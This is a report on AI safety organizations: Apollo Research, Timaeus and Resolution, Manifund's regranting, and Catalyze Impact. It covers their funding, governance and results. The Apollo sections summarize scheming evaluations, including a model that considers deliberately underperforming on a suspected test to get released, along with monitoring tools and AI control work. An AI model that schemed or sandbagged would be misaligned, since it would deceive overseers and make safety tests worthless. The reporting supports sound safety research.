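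In its first-year review, Apollo Research (2024) acknowledged that its staff had not shared their interpretability research for the first six months because they feared it would help others build more capable AI. As a result, they missed more useful criticism than they had expected, and they were unsure whether withholding the work had been the right choice. They had also tried to develop an entirely new interpretability method in about nine months, with mostly negative results.

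Apollo's work on deception went better. It concentrated on what it calls scheming, in which an AI secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In December 2024 Apollo published tests of six leading models. The researchers strongly urged the model to pursue a particular goal in some versions but not in others. Several models proved capable of scheming. Because the tests were artificial, they did not measure how often the models scheme in ordinary use.

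Apollo's staff had hoped to build a safety argument on the claim that current models were unable to scheme, but the paper led them to conclude that this argument no longer worked in general. They recommended that developers instead monitor the written reasoning of the most capable models. Apollo had tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release, and the findings appeared alongside OpenAI's safety report. Apollo was also working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to its *18-month update* (2024).

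After releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic allowed Apollo Research to publish a comparison with an earlier version of the model. Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reported that the released version schemed significantly less. In the same tests, more capable models tended to scheme more often and more skillfully, though the rates varied a lot between tasks.

In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI published a joint study of a training method that substantially reduced scheming but did not eliminate it. The results were hard to interpret because models were increasingly able to recognize tests, and a model that behaves well because it recognizes a possible test may behave differently otherwise. Wiblin discussed an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast in which a model's output raised the possibility that its task was a test and that it should deliberately do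 badly in order to be released.

By late 2025, Apollo had produced research that leading AI companies used and helped to publish. It is unclear how much of this depended on Apollo, because ARC Evals and the companies' own teams were working on related problems, and some of Apollo's founders would probably have joined them otherwise. But Apollo's researchers chose to specialize in deception when few others did, so the work probably happened sooner than it would have without Apollo.

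### Whether agendas, mentors or managers were the real shortage

Hobbhahn expected people to object that the field had enough willing workers but too few good research agendas, or too few senior people to lead them. On this view, new organizations would form on their own once someone had something worth doing. He replied that people can learn to lead research by trying it. A new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work, or taking on projects that established groups wanted to hand over, and develop its own ideas later.

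He named two fairly junior researchers whose work he would have funded with at least $500,000 for a year. One was Jesse Hoogland, whose work on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn, became the basis of the organization Timaeus. The other was Kaarel Hänni, the research lead of Cadenza Labs, a small group that was seeking money when the post appeared. These examples suggest that junior people can develop a research agenda, but both researchers already had one when he named them.

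Apollo's success is also weak evidence about how a junior team would do if it started by copying someone else's experiments, because Apollo began with an agenda and experienced researchers. Its failed interpretability project suggests that even a strong team can spend most of a year on the wrong plan, and a less experienced team might take longer to notice.

The next objection was a shortage of mentors. Hobbhahn agreed that mentoring was a major bottleneck, but thought many fairly junior people would be good at it, especially if they had managed people elsewhere. Other capable mentors worked at large AI companies, where they had good pay and good colleagues but little reason to train many newcomers. More organizations would give more people the chance to learn to mentor.

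Apollo's new staff were usually ready to contribute to main projects within one or two weeks, which means it was recruiting from the smaller group in Hobbhahn's estimate, the people who needed almost no training. He had called it a bad sign for the field that organizations could hire only such people. Apollo showed that a new organization could find them, but not that it could train the much larger number who needed half a year of help, although some of its staff did mentor newcomers through MATS.

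Hobbhahn was most confident about operations, such as finance, hiring and legal work. Before starting Apollo, he had feared that operations would be a bottleneck, but he had stopped worrying. Good people wanted these jobs, and fiscal sponsors could handle much of the work. He thought management was difficult but learnable if an organization made it a priority. Apollo's record supports him on this point, at least for a team of its size. It doubled its staff while keeping spending within 2% of budget for two full quarters, though its leaders regretted going without official advisors for the first nine months.

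Others told Hobbhahn that a few exceptional people do most of the valuable research, so it hardly matters whether the rest find jobs. He answered that nobody can reliably identify those people in advance, and that they get more done with a team around them. He also saw no reason to think the right cutoff was the few hundred people the field already employed.

A commenter asked why some of the advertised salaries were so high if there were so many good applicants. One possible reason is that AI safety groups were competing with technology companies for the strongest candidates. Apollo paid less than competitive salaries and lost some people to industry, partly because it could not make firm offers quickly enough.

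Apollo's greatest need was reliable funding. In both of its 2024 reports, it said that fundraising took up a great deal of its leaders' time. By December it had kept an average of about nine months' funding on hand, but it was still looking for donors who would commit at least $1 million regularly for several years. A large number of weaker groups would have had more trouble raising money than Apollo, one of the field's most successful new organizations, so Hobbhahn's plan needed both founders and funders to change.

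Apollo's example also cannot show that little is lost when an organization fails, because Apollo did not fail. Testing that claim would mean following the staff of groups that closed, to see whether they found other AI safety jobs and whether those jobs would otherwise have gone to someone equally good.

### From nonprofit to company

When it launched, Apollo said it might become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit. It could sell audits or tools, but its founders were wary of the incentives this would create. They wrote that ideally donors or governments would pay for everything. They said that whether to become a PBC would depend on how much donors gave and whether they could find a product that made AI safer.

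Apollo announced the change on 20 January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its research and testing was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale. Two years of difficult fundraising probably also made investment more attractive, though the announcement does not give this as a reason. The venture capital firm 50Y led the seed round, and investors offered more than Apollo wanted to take.

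Apollo announced several safeguards. It reserved the third seat on its then three-seat board for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. It will reserve the sixth seat for another if the board grows that large. The new company also bought intellectual property from the nonprofit, at a price based on an outside valuation, to avoid simply taking over what donors had paid for. The nonprofit's future was still undecided, but Apollo said its remaining money would go toward the same mission.

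The first mission director is Kokotajlo, co-author of the 2020 paper on counterproductive altruism. He resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, so he will probably speak up if he thinks Apollo is straying from its mission. But he had been an official advisor to Apollo since 2024, and he has only one of three votes, so the other two directors can outvote him unless his seat carries a veto.

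By May 2026, Apollo had a product called Watcher, which monitors AI agents that write code. It can block unwanted actions as they happen and records what the agents do so that a company can study failures later. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) also described a new three-person office in San Francisco and plans for another office in Washington. Apollo's researchers now prioritized predicting whether future models will scheme, since tests of today's models cannot establish that.

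The product fits Apollo's purpose reasonably well, because a customer who wants to stop an agent from leaking passwords is paying for skills that may also help detect scheming. The product and the purpose could still diverge if customers want protection from common mistakes and work on the rarer failures Apollo was founded to study brings in less money.

### Inside OpenAI

Apollo's other large project in 2026 depends on the cooperation of a company it examines. In September, Apollo argued that outside evaluators needed to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Serious problems can arise while a company is training a model or using it internally, it said, so testing the finished model shortly before release was not enough.

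On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators that kind of access. On 16 November the company announced a first phase with Apollo and three other organizations. Six Apollo staff were to spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether its models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the arrangement fell far short of the promise.

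Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the access did not match Altman's pledge. Under the terms he quoted, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion. It cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell its staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

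By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were disagreeing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training." OpenAI called this a mischaracterization (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standard for a credible evaluation of this kind.

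The dispute is mildly reassuring about Apollo's independence. Eleven months after taking investors' money, Apollo was willing to criticize OpenAI, one of its most important partners, while its staff were working there. But OpenAI still decides what Apollo's staff can see, as it would if Apollo had remained a nonprofit.

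## Timaeus, from small early grants to $160 million

Jesse Hoogland, one of the two junior researchers Hobbhahn had in mind in September 2023, had raised his first research money only a month earlier. Four people distributing other donors' money through the website Manifund gave his group $143,200. The group became Timaeus, which merged in 2026 into Resolution, a much larger organization. Coefficient Giving then gave Resolution $160 million. Manifund argues that those first grants alone justify everything it has spent on regranting.

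### How regranting works at Manifund

Manifund copied the idea of regranting from the FTX Future Fund and started its own program in July 2023. The program had about $2 million, $1.5 million of it from one anonymous donor, and gave 14 regrantors budgets of $50,000 to $400,000.

A grant usually starts with a conversation between a regrantor and someone who needs money, although anyone can post a proposal on the site. If the regrantor decides to fund the project, they publish their reasons, and Manifund checks that the project is genuine, legal and consistent with Manifund's mission. In 2023, Manifund expected this process to take less than two weeks. By 2025, it could deliver money to a recipient's bank account within a week of the regrantor's recommendation.

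A single Manifund regrantor can approve a grant without a committee vote. Manifund can veto the grant for any reason but expects to defer to the regrantor in most cases. It sometimes lets regrantors fund projects they advise, after a stricter check, but generally does not let them pay their own salaries. At the Long-Term Future Fund, managers score each proposal and decide whether to fund it based on the average score. Averaging protects against the unilateralist's curse, because one enthusiast cannot outweigh several doubters.

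Much therefore depends on who gets a budget. For its 2025 program, Manifund looked for people who had spotted good projects early, could spend at least five hours a month on grants, and knew people or subjects that other funders were missing. It mostly avoided professional grantmakers because they could often get the same projects funded anyway. Hobbhahn was among the first ten it chose, each of whom got a budget of at least $100,000. Manifund can also reward good choices during a program. Its *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, from 2023, announced an extra $50,000 each for two regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch.

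At the launch, a commenter objected to the choice of Rachel Weinberg, who had a $50,000 budget, calling her young, inexperienced and the partner of Manifund's founder, Austin Chen. Chen replied that they were now married, that he had consulted the board of advisors before hiring her to build the site, and that they both had budgets so they could test the site as users.

Hoogland's group had four funders, Weinberg, Hubinger, Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd. Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave the most. He had mentored Hoogland at MATS, so he knew more about him than a stranger reading the proposal would. Weinberg offered to add 10% to what others gave, and Manifund reported that Hubinger accepted.

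Even so, Chen remembered a "game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo. Everyone thought both were obviously good, but each regrantor had a reason to save their own budget and let someone else pay. A commenter on Manifund's return calculation suggested that a large funder who later backs a project should repay the small funder who went first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already does something similar with its speculation grants.

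### What Timaeus studies

The group asked for six months of funding to find out whether its approach, developmental interpretability, was worth pursuing. Researchers often study an AI model after training, but Hoogland and his colleagues wanted to watch its internal structure form during training, as a biologist might study an embryo to understand the adult animal.

Timaeus's main tool is singular learning theory. Training adjusts a model's parameters, which may number in the billions, to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. Many different parameter settings can give almost the same loss but make the model behave differently on new tasks. Researchers use the theory to try to predict which of these settings training will favor. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who first proposed the approach, discusses it in episode 31 of the podcast AXRP (2024).

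It does so partly by measuring how precisely the parameters have to be set. Around a good setting, there is a region of nearby settings whose loss is higher by less than a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of that region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. A low λ means many nearby settings work almost as well, so the solution is simple in the sense that it needs little precision.

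In the theory, a solution's score is approximately nL + λ log n, where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss, and the solution with the lowest score is preferred. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, while a complicated one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50. After 1,000 examples, the simple solution scores about 179 and the complicated one about 445. After 100,000 examples, the scores are about 11,115 and 10,576, so the complicated solution now has the lower score. A model may therefore learn a simple method first and later replace it with a more complicated one.

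Timaeus and its collaborators found this in small models that had to infer a mathematical rule from examples. The models memorized the rules when the training data contained only a few, and learned a general method when it contained many. For numbers in between, they learned the general method first and then switched to memorizing. The researchers also showed that small language models learn in stages, first learning which words tend to follow each other and later learning to continue patterns from earlier in a text. The local learning coefficient sometimes revealed a new stage when the loss did not.

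These papers tested the theory, and by early 2025 the team had applied its measurements to models with billions of parameters. Timaeus acknowledged that two of the first papers were mostly or entirely finished before it launched in October 2023.

Later work came closer to something a developer could use. *Structural Inference* (2025) describes how to change the training data slightly, measure how each part of a small language model responds, and infer the model's internal structure from the responses. *Patterning* (2026) describes the reverse process, which starts with a desired structure and calculates which changes to the data should produce it. In several experiments, those changes had the predicted effects.

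If this worked on the most advanced models, developers might be able to choose data that reliably taught a model to behave as intended. But Timaeus said in its review of 2024 that its results had not yet established whether the science would improve safety. Hoogland's team had also warned in the first proposal that better theory might help people build more capable AI. The team considered this risk quite low for the first year, was less confident about later years, and planned a confidential assessment of it.

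### From a six-month project to Resolution

In the fall of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Timaeus about $455,000, bringing the year's total to $599,700. The staff grew from four people to eight, and Timaeus had about $2.5 million available for 2025. Much of that came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended two grants totaling $1,557,000 in January 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025).

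In *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus asked for $670,000 on Manifund so that it could operate for about a year rather than six months. It received $80,680.

Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) explains that the organization did not complete any of the four projects as proposed. It never built a planned detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, although other researchers completed a similar project. It did not publish its work on telling real understanding from memorization, dropped a project on jailbreaking, and turned the fourth into a position paper and later research, including *Patterning*. Timaeus received 12% of the money it had requested and could hardly have done everything, but the proposal was meant to produce practical safety tools and it mostly produced more research.

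In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging with part of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, to form Resolution. Four of Resolution's seven founders came from Timaeus and three from the institute, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Resolution wants to find principled reasons to expect that a superintelligent AI will behave well before anyone trains one, and it wants AI to do much of the research.

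Resolution's founders chose one large organization over several small ones. They thought groups that exchange ideas every six months would have very few chances to learn from each other if superintelligence arrived within a few years. A large organization could also afford the security that AI companies may demand before sharing their best models, and it would find it easier to raise money. Hobbhahn had argued in 2023 for many new groups, partly to employ junior people whom nobody was hiring. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years but does not plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring. Its founders acknowledged that this might leave such people with fewer opportunities, and that Resolution might compete with other new groups for experienced researchers.

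Coefficient Giving confirmed its grant six weeks after the first conversation. It committed $108 million and made another $52 million conditional on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. It is the only funder so far, although Resolution hopes to find others. The $108 million includes a small budget for regranting, which is how the organization itself was first funded.

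### Whether one regrant repaid the program

Manifund treats the $143,200 its regrantors gave Timaeus in 2023 as if it had bought shares in a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times the $599,700 Timaeus raised that year. The regrantors' share would now be worth about $7.6 million. Manifund concluded that this single investment would more than pay back the $5.2 million it had spent on all its regranting.

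The regrantors supplied 23.9% of the 2023 money, so by Manifund's method their regrants are worth 23.9% of whatever part of the new grant one credits to Timaeus.

| Share of grant credited to Timaeus | Value of the regrants, full $160 million | Value, $108 million base only |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.9 million | $1.3 million |
| 14% | $5.3 million | $3.6 million |
| 20% | $7.6 million | just under $5.2 million |
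| 50% | $19.1 million | $12.9 million |

The claim holds if Timaeus deserves at least about 14% of the credit, and clearly fails at 5%. If the conditional $52 million is never paid, the threshold rises to about 20%, the figure Manifund chose.

A 20% share for Timaeus looks low given who founded Resolution. Manifund estimated that about half of the founding team came from Timaeus, and the founders said their experience of working together was one of the main reasons for the merger. However, Irving might have raised almost as much without Timaeus, which would justify a much lower share, but this is hard for anyone outside Coefficient Giving to judge.

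Manifund also assumes that Timaeus sold the same amount of "impact equity" every year. In a real startup, each new round shrinks earlier investors' share of the company. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself each year, the three later rounds would have cut the regrantors' stake to 51% of its original size. The return would then be about 27-fold, or $3.9 million, less than the program cost. Even with the 20% credit and the full grant, the claim holds only if each round sold less than about 12%.

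It is also unclear how much difference the regrants made. Jesse Richardson reviewed the program's grants in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, shortly after joining Manifund in 2025. He thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway, and that Manifund had got it started several months sooner. Hoogland agreed about the timing, and was fairly sure that the regrantors' public endorsements had also helped him win over the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A few months may be valuable when AI is advancing quickly, but much less so than a 24% stake in everything Timaeus became.

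The larger problem is that the calculation treats money raised as safety achieved. A startup's investors get rich only if somebody eventually expects it to make a profit, but Resolution's $160 million is a cost. If Resolution spent it all and learned nothing, Manifund's method would still show a 53-fold return. Resolution's founders say that all of their research bets could fail, and that no nonprofit working on alignment theory, a group that includes Timaeus, has yet changed how companies build the most advanced models. Irving told 80,000 Hours that no current method for supervising increasingly strong AI definitely works at scale.

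The field's largest funder had followed Timaeus since at least early 2025, and the grant shows that it thought the founders were worth backing at a scale it had never tried before in AI safety. That is good evidence that the four regrantors can recognize promising people. It will take longer to find out whether the research makes AI safer.

### The other early regrants

Manifund judges the program by a few successes, arguing that most of the value in giving comes from rare hits. Several of its other small grants went to people who later did well. In October 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's research on whether AI systems might be conscious. Long founded Eleos AI a year later, raised more than $2 million for it, and assessed the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Neuronpedia got its first $2,500 from regrantors and became a tool that researchers at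 Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to look inside models. ChinaTalk, then a newsletter with a budget of $35,000 a year, received about $37,000 and grew into an organization with five full-time staff.

Becker's grants are better evidence than most that regranting finds projects other funders would miss. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, he wrote that Long and two other recipients had asked for funding only because of him. He was the first donor to almost all the projects he chose, and most later raised significant money elsewhere. Apollo's $335,000 in regrants is weaker evidence, as Manifund admits, because Apollo already had about $2 million from larger funders.

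Richardson also named three regrants that he thought were poor uses of the program:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI for a new test of advanced models. The proposal was confidential and gave few details, Epoch already had large funders, and Richardson feared that such tests help companies make AI more capable.
- Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publishing project at the Center for AI Safety, which he runs. Richardson thought a donor who wanted to support the center could simply have given to it directly. Hendrycks objected that the publication, AI Frontiers, was only a couple of weeks old.
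- Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a policy group whose leaders Richardson considered inexperienced for how fast they were growing. Gleave still supported the grant, partly because SaferAI could not take Open Philanthropy's money.

These grants totaled $550,000, nearly four times as much as the Timaeus regrants. Chen stressed that they were bad examples of what regranting adds, though not necessarily bad grants. But the Epoch grant shows how much a regrant can depend on one person's judgment. Aschenbrenner made it alone, and Richardson published his worry about harm later, in a review of past grants.

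Smaller disappointments are easier to find than outright failures. Regrantors gave $9,000 toward a 2024 survey of AI safety research. The survey came out as planned but got about half as many upvotes as the previous year's. Its author had also hoped to make a polished version for policymakers, but it never appeared.

Manifund's full record, *Where regrantors give*, lists 331 grants to 201 projects by mid-2026. It gives the amounts and the regrantors' reasons but not the results, so nobody can work out a failure rate from it. The 2025 program made 146 grants, including $100,000 for a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI, $10,000 for an AI safety musical and $1,150 for an experiment in needing less sleep. Some of these were meant to be long shots. To find its greatest successes, Manifund asked Claude to rank the grants and used most of the top names, but it has not published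 a matching list of the worst grants.

The same record shows that regrantors also fund existing groups. Forethought, a research organization whose earlier work several of them admired, received the most in the 2025 program, $365,000 of about $2 million. Lyptus Research, a young group in Sydney, came second with $150,000.

Manifund hoped to raise $5 million for 2026, enough to give 15 proven regrantors budgets of $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each. It also began inviting people to give away $50,000 or more of their own money through the site. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* describes this as a way to fund individuals and groups that are not yet registered charities. *Who we'd like as regrantors* lists Hoogland among the people Manifund would like to recruit.

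### Other funders

Besides Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund was the funder most open to new organizations. It helped fund both Timaeus and Apollo in their first year and, by public estimates, gave about $35 million in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund still made small grants to individuals and new projects, but in 2026 it was reorganizing and applicants could expect delays. Two new funders that year also accepted applications from young projects. Lightcone Commons planned four funding rounds a year, and BlueDot Impact, a training organization, had started making quick grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which began in 2023, fills urgent gaps quickly and has made loans and investments as well as grants.

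Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025. It has mostly funded organizations that were already running. According to Manifund, it rarely considers grants of less than $200,000, which is more than Timaeus needed to start. In August 2023 the Longtermism Fund (2023) announced two AI grants on Longview's recommendation, neither of which created a new organization. One was $110,000 for interpretability research at Harvard, and the other was $220,000 for ARC Evals.

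Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mainly funds academic research. So does the UK's Alignment Project, which Irving's former team ran. It started in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and later grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round received more than 800 applications and funded 60 of them, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The winners included economists at Yale and MIT, physicists at Stanford, and LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. These grants let experienced researchers enter the field without leaving their jobs, but they are of little use to someone who needs a year's salary to start an organization. Timaeus did get money from the UK institute after it was established,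 for a paper on how far models can be compressed.

Having more funders has probably helped established groups most. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022, secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 and planned to expand its research staff from 15 to at least 30. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters. FAR.AI has enough backers to continue if it loses one, but Resolution does not yet, despite its money.

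Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, more than all the other funders mentioned here combined. A founder could now get a first $50,000 elsewhere, but one who wanted to employ dozens of people would probably still need to ask Coefficient Giving.

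## Catalyze Impact and other nonprofit incubators

Charity Entrepreneurship is a London incubator that mostly starts charities in global health and animal welfare. Its staff spend months comparing ideas and recommend a few that they think deserve a new charity. They then train a cohort of would-be founders, who can apply without an idea or a co-founder. The founders try working with different partners, and the incubator gives seed grants to the teams with the best plans.

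Charity Entrepreneurship reports giving out $3.6 million in seed grants. It estimates that many of its charities are as much as 20 to 60 times more cost-effective than those ranked highest by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. An incubator's estimates of its own success deserve some suspicion. In global health, other people can check them, for instance by counting the children a charity has vaccinated, but AI safety incubators have no comparable outcome to count.

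Donors had repeatedly offered Charity Entrepreneurship money to incubate AI safety projects. Asked about this around the time Catalyze Impact started, a senior staff member replied that Charity Entrepreneurship wasn't short of money and did not expect to work on AI however much was available. When pressed for the real reason, they said that nobody on the staff considered AI the most important cause. The staff's reasons varied, but most were close to a doubt that anyone could know enough about the problem.

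It is unclear whether Charity Entrepreneurship has changed its mind since. Its research for the February 2026 cohort included climate projects that would also benefit human health or animals. Either way, someone else had to try the cohort model on AI safety.

### Catalyze's plan and its budget

Alexandra Bos started Catalyze Impact in 2023, a year after reaching the top 3% of more than 1,000 applicants to Charity Entrepreneurship's program. Her colleagues were Kay Kozaronek, a co-founder of Cadenza Labs, and Gábor Szórád, who had managed teams of up to 8,200 people. They argued, much as Hobbhahn had, that more organizations were needed because there were too few jobs for the researchers who wanted to work on AI safety.

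Catalyze copied Charity Entrepreneurship's cohorts, but not its practice of having staff choose what founders will work on. Instead, it planned to admit researchers with their own proposals and pair them with people who could run an organization. A panel of outside experts would judge whether each proposal was promising, had a clear path to impact and could grow. This spared Catalyze the research that had occupied Snodin's team, but it meant that the quality of the cohort was limited by the ideas applicants brought.

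Catalyze Impact asked for $635,000 to run a three-month program for up to 20 people, or about $32,000 per participant. The largest costs were housing in London, stipends for participants, and eight months' pay for a staff of four. The team said it would attempt a smaller version if it raised at least $260,000.

Ryan Kidd of MATS gave Catalyze $15,000, enough for three months at the team's rate of spending. His reasons were that he knew of nobody else preparing to start an AI safety incubator, and that many MATS participants wanted to found something but had no business experience and few possible co-founders. He worried that Bos and Kozaronek had not built up an organization before, and that there might be too few senior researchers to lead many new ones. He advised a small trial first. Kidd was also an unpaid advisor to Catalyze, had co-founded the London office it hoped to use, and expected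 funders to judge MATS partly by what its alumni went on to do. He disclosed all of this, but it makes his support weaker evidence of outside demand.

By about June 2024, Catalyze had raised roughly $130,000, half of its stated minimum. It went ahead with an adjusted program, which began in November, most of a year later than planned.

### From application to seed funding

Catalyze Impact recruited three kinds of founder: people with technical experience and a good understanding of AI safety, people who could handle matters such as finance, hiring and contracts, and people with some of both. Applicants had to have a preliminary plan for a research organization or be willing to join someone who had one.

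The first phase took place online in November and December. Participants worked on short projects with possible co-founders, which let them develop their proposals and find out whether they got along. At the end, pairs that wanted to continue needed Catalyze's approval.

Those who continued spent January together in London, working on their organizations and preparing to raise money. They had regular access to mentors and could request a stipend. Catalyze had originally planned one month online and two in London. Its list of ways to save money began with running more of the program online, which it warned would make co-founders harder to assess.

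The program ended with introductions to donors and investors. Catalyze Impact had set up a seed funding circle for nonprofits, open to anyone able to give at least $15,000 a year, and a separate network for investors. Each round of the circle would feature three to six proposals, and a new organization could hope for about $50,000 to $300,000. Donors could choose which proposals to fund or leave the decision to an expert regrantor.

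### The eleven organizations

More than 200 people applied, and Catalyze Impact introduced eleven organizations when the program was over. Their founders described these plans in early 2025:

| Organization | Aim | Legal form | Money sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Test whether AI models can get around safeguards | Probably nonprofit | $400,000 |
| Jacques Thibodeau's unnamed company | Give safety researchers AI agents and tools | Public benefit corporation | $400,000 |
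| TamperSec | Build a box that detects tampering with AI hardware | Company | Up to $1.5 million, plus $500,000 for a side project |
| Netholabs | Record mouse brains as a step toward emulating whole brains | Company | No figure given |
| More Light | Protect insiders who speak up about AI companies | Nonprofit | About $700,000 |
| Lyra Research | Use AI agents to automate safety research | Probably nonprofit | $100,000 |
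| Luthien | Make practical tools for controlling untrustworthy AI | Nonprofit | $500,000 |
| Live Theory | Develop research methods that adapt to their context | Nonprofit at first | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| Anchor Research | Test how AI agents behave over days or weeks | Probably nonprofit | $50,000 to $200,000 |
| Aintelope | Imitate the brain mechanisms behind cooperation | Nonprofit | 475,000, currency not stated |
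| AI Leadership Collective | Run fellowships for employees of AI companies | Nonprofit | $264,000 for six months |

Catalyze's eleven organizations are far more than the one that Rethink Priorities launched for roughly $400,000. If the full cost of Catalyze's pilot was close to $130,000, each organization cost about $12,000.

But some of the eleven were already under way when they joined Catalyze. Jonathan Happel had been working full time on TamperSec since September 2024, with support from three other programs and funders. Netholabs was planning its third animal research facility. About four people were already spending much of their time on Live Theory. For groups like these, the program was more like a few months of coaching.

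At the end of the program, seven of the eleven organizations listed a single founder, and nine of the 16 founders (56%) had a co-founder. Thibodeau and Ronak Mehta, the founder of Lyra, soon combined their projects as Coordinal Research, which raises that share to 69%.

### Results against the original targets

Catalyze had aimed for at least 60% of participants to find a co-founder through the program and still be working with that person four months later. The 69% figure is above that target but probably overstates the program's success, because it leaves out participants who never started an organization and counts any pairs who met elsewhere.

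The fundraising target was much more ambitious. Catalyze wanted at least 30% of the organizations, or four of the eleven, to each raise more than $1 million within a year. Of the ten that gave a figure, only TamperSec was asking for that much when the program ended. The three organizations that Catalyze later described as promising had received nearly $190,000, $110,000 and $15,000 through its seed circle. Unless several of the others raised far more than these three, Catalyze missed the target by a wide margin.

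Catalyze also hoped that the new organizations would do good research within two years, by early 2027, such as at least four papers presented at leading machine learning conferences. Papers may be the wrong measure for this cohort, because not all of the organizations are the technical research groups Catalyze had planned to incubate. More Light offers legal and security help, TamperSec makes hardware, and Luthien set out to make software.

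Luthien raised the most of the three. Its founder, Jai Dhyani, had been a machine learning engineer at Meta and Amazon. He wanted to put AI control into everyday use, starting with coding assistants that occasionally misbehave. AI control means assuming that a model may be working against its users and adding checks that should prevent serious damage even if it is.

The seed circle got Luthien started quickly, but mostly with money already meant for AI safety. In his Manifund proposal, Dhyani listed $150,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, $30,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the rest from individuals. Catalyze had hoped to raise money that would not otherwise have gone to AI safety, but in Luthien's case it may have done more to speed up a grant than to increase total funding for the field.

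Luthien later became a public benefit corporation to join an investor-backed program in early 2026. Dhyani closed the project that summer. In *Developing AI Control for Immediate Real-World Use*, Dhyani named the project's main output as the Luthien Proxy, free software that applies control measures to the AI models people use.

Dhyani then used about $30,000 left over from Luthien to start Separatrix, a nonprofit project, with his partner. Separatrix's *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs* describes research on whether people can make AI models more cooperative by never deceiving them, even in tests. Dhyani said that his experience at Luthien had motivated much of this work. According to the transactions listed on his Manifund profile, donors have since given Separatrix about $205,000 through the site, more than Luthien received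 there. Hobbhahn had this kind of outcome in mind when he argued that the field loses little if an organization fails.

### Coordinal Research and the limits of a small start

Mehta also closed his organization, Coordinal, in 2026, and his case is less encouraging. He had left a job as a machine learning engineer, joined Catalyze, and decided that AI agents should help with safety research before they transformed the rest of AI development. A researcher would describe an experiment in a sentence or two, and Coordinal's software would write the code, run it and report the results.

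Mehta told Catalyze that he could not imagine Coordinal Research existing without the program, and he still called the program great in Coordinal's post-mortem. But co-founder matching, the most emphasized part of the program, did not work for him. His first partnership ended in late January 2025, before the program was over. He and Thibodeau separated in October, and a third partnership lasted from November to the following January. Mehta blamed nobody and thought both later separations were right. He came to believe that "you need a cofounder" was partly a way for funders to reduce their own risk, and that he should have worked alone from the start.

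The seed money also came less directly than Catalyze's summary suggests. The main funder turned down both Mehta and Thibodeau when they pitched at Catalyze. A contact at a shared office reintroduced them in April, and after Mehta spent about three hours on one email, Coordinal raised $125,000 in exchange for a right to future shares. Catalyze had called Coordinal a nonprofit, but the two founders set it up as a company.

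That sum was well within the range Catalyze advertised, but Mehta thought it was far too small. More than half went on computing and contractors, and the rest could not pay two people in the San Francisco area for more than six months. He suggested that small grants may do more harm than good if they keep a founder going without paying for the work.

The example of Timaeus only partly supports him. Timaeus began with about $36,000 per person for six months, even less than Coordinal's $62,500 per founder, but received a much larger grant within months. A small first grant may be enough when a larger one follows soon, but a seed network cannot guarantee that.

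Mehta made one last attempt in early 2026. He tested his system on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. With about $30,000 of computing, he raised its average score from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month. But a friend who tried the app could not work out how to use it, and newer models soon matched or beat his RE-Bench results. Coefficient Giving had asked him for a budget, and he sent one for $1 million. In April it declined to fund him, citing a lack of research experience.

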